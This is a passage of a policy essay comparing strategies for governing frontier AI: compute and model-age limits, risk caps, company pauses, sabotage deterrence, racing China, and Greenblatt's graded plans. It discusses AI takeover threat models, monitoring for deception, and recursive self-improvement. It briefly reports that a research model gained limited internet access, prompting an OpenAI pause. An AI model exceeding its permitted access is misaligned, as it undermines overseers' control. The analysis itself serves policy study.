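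| Compute shares: at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Slows AI most at lower capability levels, where extra time is worth less |
| Older models: only AI trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap: assessors estimate each company's risk, which must stay below a limit | Assessors may be wrong, or give in to pressure |

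The rule about older models comes closest to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If time horizons double every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest one can. The rule also slows development most when AI is improving fastest. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will speed up development much could therefore accept the rule, because they would expect it to cause little delay.

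The group thinks a risk cap would be best if governments could run it well, because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods and not just for waiting. In its example, racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap lowers this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The cap allows a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. If three companies each ran the full 1 per cent, the total risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months, so a monthly cap does little unless the number of months is also limited.

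### What one company can do alone

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause work without waiting for a law or for its rivals. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

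These were real pauses, and the second led to lasting changes. But they were short, each responded to a specific problem, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. If a rival's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by less than 7 per cent in 11 days but eightfold in a year. A company can therefore stop for a repair without falling far behind, but it would fall far behind if it spent a year on alignment research while everyone else carried on.

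Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies work out how fast they can safely advance and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception is reasonable for any one company, but every company tends to think its rivals are less careful. If each could decide for itself when the exception applied, companies might abandon their limits as soon as the race became close.

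Amodei hopes that competition can also work in favour of safety. In this "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a careful practice, job candidates choose the company because of it, and rivals copy it to attract staff. This can spread measures that cost little compared with the value of a good researcher, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

### Commercial motives and competition law

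A company that helps set limits on AI development may choose limits that suit it. Large developers can bear rules with high fixed costs more easily than new ones can, and a limit on progress can protect whoever is ahead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes it easier for companies to agree, but firms that wanted to preserve their position would also be expected to favor such an arrangement. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose Plan A strongly because they would lose that position.

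A commercial motive doesn't make a proposal wrong. The best check is whether the rule would burden its sponsor. Embedded evaluators are a small burden on Anthropic, but a strict limit on using new models for AI research would be a large one, since AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration in its research. If Anthropic supported a specific limit of that kind, with penalties, there would be much less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

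Antitrust law is another obstacle. American competitors who agree to limit what they sell, or how quickly they improve it, risk breaking the law even if their purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, since in 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case.

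Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence, which gives the companies involved a defence against antitrust claims. But the simplest solution is a law that imposes the same limit on each company, because then the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything and none could quietly drop out.

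### The lead over China

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but it would make that judgment itself.

Export controls on chips are part of the same argument. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI, and that they have a large advantage in compute partly because of those controls. A longer lead gives the United States more room to slow down alone. If the lead is only a few months, every safety measure that takes time seems to help China catch up.

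The AI Futures Project thinks American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States has a six-month lead and cuts its speed by half. If China's progress were wholly independent, the lead would disappear in a year. If half of China's progress came from copying, and that half slowed as much as American progress did, the lead would still disappear, but in two years.

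Trying to stay ahead of China is hard to combine with seeking an agreement. In *AI 2040*, fear of losing helps persuade China to sign, so the American lead and the export controls that protect it may be useful before a deal. But in return for signing, China gets an end to its disadvantage. Amodei would seek cooperation on safety while keeping the controls, which offers China much less. That might be enough to get China to agree to an incident hotline, but probably not to binding limits on how fast it develops AI.

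### Whether a slow race is easier to verify than a ban

A ban is easier to check than a slow race at a known data centre. Inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Under a slow race, they also have to judge whether each training run stays below the ceiling and uses permitted methods. The AI Futures Project's own proposals reflect this. Its domestic options begin with a pause because that is simplest to enforce, and Plan A begins with a halt to all new training.

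Hidden sites are a problem for both plans, because a state can hardly prove it has none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this burden of proving a negative among the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security, but says verification may still be workable. Inspectors would have to search for quite small clusters under MIRI's agreement. Plan A also needs a search, but open research would give inspectors a good idea of what a secret project could achieve with the chips it might have.

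A slow race may also reduce the temptation to cheat. If everybody has access to steadily improving AI, a state gains less from a secret project than it would during a ban, and it has more to lose if others find out. But permitted data centres would hold far more compute, so a government that openly broke the agreement could advance much faster before anyone stopped it.

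## Accounts on which more paths are open

A ban and a slow race both need governments to agree on limits and enforce them. Other writers think safety depends mainly on something else, such as stronger institutions, a credible threat of sabotage or an American lead. Most of these writers reject at least one of the five premises of the narrow-path argument. Advocates of an American lead accept all five but give the opposite advice.

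### Why institutions may set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject premise 1, that the default course is likely to end in catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

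Their reason is that a better model changes little by itself. Somebody has to invent a method, turn it into a product and persuade people to use it, and then organisations have to rearrange their work around it. In the standard example, power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after factory owners redesigned their factories around many small motors instead of one steam engine. People adopt new technology even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

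Suppose a medical technology takes 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into a product and 15 to spread through hospitals. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 years to only 18.2.

A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be harmful or unpredictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that cars and social media had large effects on society that nobody foresaw. They also describe their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Someone could therefore accept the whole theory as the most likely course of events and still put a 10 per cent chance on catastrophe, which many people would think high enough to justify strong precautions.

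### What rapid progress does to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is about how quickly society changes, so faster progress in AI doesn't refute it. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with them about safety but thought the economic evidence was on their side. According to their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But those figures would also fit the early years of a much faster change. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

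By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani and had adjusted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. They argue that chief executives who expect a century of progress in a few years neglect the obstacles, as do many of the industry's critics, who focus on slowing AI down. People who want to protect existing professions and rules see the obstacles but tend to treat them as permanent.

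Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that society benefits from AI sooner and copes with it better. For example, if clinical trials will limit how quickly AI produces new medicines, they would ask how to speed up the trials without making them less safe.

Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for them, because AI research faces few of these obstacles. An AI company can start using its own new model within days. If a research tool takes 2 years to invent but only 0.3 years to build and adopt, inventing it ten times as fast cuts the total from 2.3 years to 0.5. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and the resulting models will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence that such a loop has begun.

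Kapoor and colleagues reply that most tests of AI's ability to do research use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR's staff had a similar experience with AI-designed evaluations.

This evidence is about particular models and may not hold for the next ones. Runaway progress also may not require an AI that can write a publishable paper, since much AI research is engineering with measurable results, such as reducing the compute a training run needs. But Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, so they may find out if they are wrong. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of a sudden leap in capabilities and saw no need to plan for them. They now want early warning of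 such a leap, which brings them closer to Barnett, although they would probably react to the warning differently.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply their argument about slow adoption to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. To counter misuse, they propose resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power companies would get help finding weaknesses in their computer systems. Firms that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully, and governments would track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

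Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools to fix their own software, which they could search more thoroughly than outsiders could. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that teenagers could at one point bring down major websites, but people managed it without banning the tools.

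They oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, which acts on anticipated instead of demonstrated harms, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal policymaking. In their view, the more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention, and licences for releasing models a much more serious one. MIRI's proposed limits on research would have the first two features, though a treaty that a legislature debated and ratified would not have the third.

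On premise 3, Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with the people who fear a closing window. They think rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, so any attempt to keep dangerous AI from spreading will become less effective over time. Barnett concludes that governments should secure the chips while they can, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on a barrier that one cheaper training method could break.

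They also write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This argument is strong for capabilities that already exist but weaker for the next frontier model, which will need an enormous number of chips. So a government might sensibly use resilience to deal with existing capabilities and chip controls to deal with new frontier models.

Resilience is harder to achieve if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, organisations adopt technology slowly, because they will also be slow to adopt defences, and attackers won't wait for them. A software company might fix its products in the few months before open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks, but a small hospital probably wouldn't secure its systems in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government is bad at the patient coordination this requires. Their account therefore also includes a closing window,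 since they warn that the government may have to take harsher and less effective measures later if it doesn't improve.

Resilience would also not be enough against a superintelligence that could permanently disempower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor include alignment among their defences, but they can make resilience central only because they doubt such a system is coming.

### Deterrence by sabotage

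Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang take superintelligence much more seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they accept that an unrestrained race could be catastrophic but reject premise 2, because they think states can hold one another back before signing a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and using AI to build up a country's economy and armed forces.

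Under deterrence, a state that feared permanent domination by a rival close to superintelligence would signal its alarm and threaten sabotage. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. Expecting this, the rival would never try for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the activity most worth deterring is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely on its own. They consider sabotage feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. Barnett and Scher reject deterrence through the threat of sabotage as too dangerous, but accept that the world may end up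 with it by default.

### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A state that survives a first strike can destroy the attacker, so neither side attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this mathematically with a race to AGI. Let *V* be the prize for a successful first strike, *D* the damage if it fails, *I* its cost and π its chance of success. If waiting means survival, which counts as zero, striking is worthwhile only when

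*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 910. A more destructive war raises the threshold, which is why the threat of retaliation works.

The loser of an AI race has no second strike. The winner dominates everyone else if it controls its AI, and everyone shares the ruin if it loses control. Suppose a state believes that its rival will race anyway, with the same chance π of keeping control. The state then faces the same risk of damage *D* whether it races or waits, so that risk no longer discourages it from racing. *D* cancels out, and racing is worthwhile whenever *V* > *I*/π. With the same numbers, the threshold falls from 910 to 10.

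Sabotage changes this calculation by making a project less likely to finish, and so less worth starting. If each side can stop the other's project 90 per cent of the time, the threshold rises tenfold, to 100. This deters racing, but much less than the threat of nuclear retaliation does in this example.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence differ, and think many critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Because the sabotage comes before the rival succeeds, MAIM doesn't require an arsenal that can survive an attack, and the victim doesn't even need to know who was responsible. They hope only that MAIM will prevent a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can build a more stable system with inspections.

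### Detection and escalation

A state can only threaten a dangerous project it has detected. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that detection is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether the AI inside is answering customers or designing its successor.

Missing a rival's fully automated research programme, or attacking because of a false alarm, could be disastrous. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of starting such a programme in a given year. Suppose also that spies detect a real programme 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. One alarm in three would then be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would often attack an ordinary AI company.

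Even a correct alarm may come too late. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. *AI 2040* forecasts about two months from top-expert AI to superintelligence, which is at the short end of that range and would leave little time to verify an alarm, issue a warning and see whether the rival complied. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on earlier red lines if this one proved too late, but that would require the inspections that MAIM is supposed to do without at first.

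Abecassis and several RAND researchers also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, whereas defying the threat leaves a chance of winning. This overlooks the state's data centres, which it could keep using for business if it stopped short of automated research, but could lose if it provoked an air strike. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

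That protection could make the arrangement more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals would lose these milder threats and have only missile attacks left, which could start a war. So MAIM also depends on a window, which lasts only as long as projects stay visible and easy to disrupt.

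In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart. If neither can, the main reason for sabotage disappears, and so does much of the argument for racing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one.

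They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is partly right, since states might attack one another's AI projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that announces it may sabotage foreign data centres makes it easier for others to justify doing the same. Their example of preemption is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 didn't settle the conflict, and by the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

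### The American race as a narrow path

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, is the best-known argument that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. He extrapolated trends in compute and algorithms, and called it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected such systems to compress a decade of progress into a year or less, and the resulting superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear weapons. He predicted that the US government would take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

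This is also a narrow-path claim. Its premises have the same form as MIRI's but different contents.

| Premise | MIRI | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| The default is catastrophic | Companies build misaligned superintelligence | China steals the key discoveries and wins, or forces a reckless finish |
| Most alternatives fail | Racing and light regulation lead to loss of control | Pausing or sharing the technology gives up the lead |
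| Options are disappearing | Chips spread and algorithms improve | Secrets leak and rivals catch up |
| The loss is hard to reverse | Nobody can prove that a dangerous model is gone | Nobody can take back stolen secrets or overthrow the winner |
| Governments should act early | Build an off switch and halt | Secure the laboratories and build faster |

Aschenbrenner took the problem of alignment seriously but thought it solvable. He wanted the United States to have a long lead, partly so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. A lead of two years would allow that, unlike a lead of two months.

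In 2024 he warned that unless laboratories greatly improved their security, they would leak the crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much Chinese spies have learned, but the leading companies are close together. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimates that Anthropic may end up with less than a month's lead to use for alignment research. If that is right, the lead that was supposed to make racing safe has largely gone, unless the government forces other American companies to slow down too.

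American politicians had already adopted much of this thinking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that racing creates three dangers: the United States might be overtaken, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of the AI.

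The second danger could arise even if nobody builds superintelligence. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments may each think they are ahead. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had broken into its military computers. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might hand launch decisions to AI, or fire first. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could be enough to start a war.

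They add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American racing might create the rival that is supposed to justify it. China's apparent stance is a good reason to test its intentions before assuming the worst, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

### What could decide between a race and a halt

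Both sides appeal to urgency, so it can't settle the matter. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to control superintelligence and whether an agreement with China would hold.

A worked example shows how these questions interact. It counts loss of control as a loss of 100 and domination by a rival as a loss of 60. It assumes that racing gives the United States an 80 per cent chance of beating its rival if nobody loses control. A failed attempt at a deal uses up time and lowers that chance to 50 per cent. A deal that holds rules out domination and cuts the risk of losing control to a fifth.

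| Chance that a deal holds | Trying for a deal is better if the risk of losing control in a race exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 60% | 0% |

On these invented numbers, someone who thinks deals almost never hold should race unless alignment looks very unlikely to succeed. Someone who thinks a deal is more likely than not to hold should try for one even if alignment is fairly easy. The two camps often argue about which AI company is ahead, but the answer would change these figures only a little.

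Some evidence would help in choosing between a race and a halt. The case for racing would be stronger if researchers repeatedly predicted how new models would behave before training them. If China let inspectors into its data centres and they found no large hidden sites, that would strengthen the case for a halt. But a shrinking American lead is poor evidence for either side, because supporters of a race could take it as a reason to hurry and supporters of a halt could take it as proof that the race can't be won safely.

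The two strategies also conflict. A successful race produces the kind of model that Barnett thinks nobody can verifiably delete, so it would permanently rule out the other strategy. Until such a model exists, better security and a count of the world's chips would help both.

### Plans graded by political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, matches the plan to how much governments and companies are willing to do instead of choosing a single path.

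| Plan | Political will | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement removes most of the race | About ten years |
| B | The US government makes protecting its companies' lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company will spend its lead on safety, with little government help | Two to nine months |
| D | The leading company does little, but a small group inside it cares | Hardly any |

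Greenblatt thinks Plan A is by far the safest. *AI 2040* describes a deal of roughly this kind. But he expects less political will than Plan A requires, so he also wants people to prepare for the lower levels. The small group in Plan D might persuade its company to monitor its AI systems closely and to run tests for deception that need few resources. These measures could lower the risk, though they wouldn't make anyone safe. Greenblatt accepts that the danger is serious, but he ranks policies instead of sorting them, as premise 2 does, into those that work and those that fail. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* relies on a similar hope that imperfect measures could help.

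Whether this is better than insisting on one path depends on how much safety each extra month adds. Suppose solving alignment takes *T* years on average, and the chance of finishing within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

| Time bought | Chance of success if *T* = 1 | Chance of success if *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Plan C) | 39% | 2% |
| 2 years (Plan B) | 86% | 10% |
| 10 years (Plan A) | Almost 100% | 39% |

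If alignment takes about a year, every step up the ranking is valuable and even Plan C has a reasonable chance of working. If it takes about 20 years, only an international agreement offers much hope, and the ranking starts to resemble the narrow-path claim.

The answer also affects which goal campaigners should pursue. Suppose a global campaign has a 2 per cent chance of moving the world from Plan D to Plan A, and a company campaign has a 10 per cent chance of moving the leading company from Plan D to Plan C. If we assume Plan D gains no time, then when *T* is 1, the company campaign adds 3.9 percentage points to the chance of success and the global campaign adds 2. When *T* is 20, the company campaign adds only about 0.2 points and the global campaign adds 0.8.

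The conditions a plan depends on can also change. Plan C requires a lead of at least two months, so if CA23 is right about Anthropic, a conscientious company might now have little more time than one in Plan D. A company that prepares for Plan C by racing to gain a lead may also make Plan A harder to reach, since other countries will see it racing. Greenblatt's ranking is useful for deciding what to do with the political will that exists, but people could easily treat a lower plan as permission to stop trying for a higher one.

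*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* proposes comparing strategies by the conditions they depend on, and interprets Barnett and Scher's analysis as showing that a global halt depends on the fewest conditions. But some conditions are much harder to meet than others, and a halt would require a great deal from governments.

### The accounts compared

The table below includes plans for restraint alongside their rivals. The last column gives an observation that should make each account's supporters less confident, though it might not refute the account.

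| Account | Main danger | Scarce resource | Deadline | Advice | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher | Misaligned superintelligence | The ability to control chips and research | Before a model can automate AI research | Build an off switch, then halt | Safety methods keep passing tests on much more capable models |
| *AI 2040* | A race to superintelligence | Trust backed by inspections | A US-China deal by 2029 | Develop AI slowly and openly | Inspectors keep finding large hidden sites |
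| Winter and Bullock | Unprepared governments | Expertise and information | Before transformative AI, perhaps within ten years | Prepare now, regulate when the need is clear | A well-informed government still can't act in time |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse and weak institutions | The capacity to adapt | Before dangerous capabilities spread | Invest in resilience | AI does open-ended research well and progress then accelerates sharply |
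| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | One state's bid for dominance | Visible, vulnerable projects | Before AI research is fully automated | Threaten sabotage and negotiate red lines | A state discovers a rival's automated research too late |
| Aschenbrenner | An authoritarian state wins | The American lead | About 2027 | Secure the laboratories and race | China accepts limits that others can verify |
| Greenblatt | Takeover by misaligned AI | Political will | Varies with the plan | Follow the best plan available and seek a better one | Extra months of safety work barely reduce the risk |
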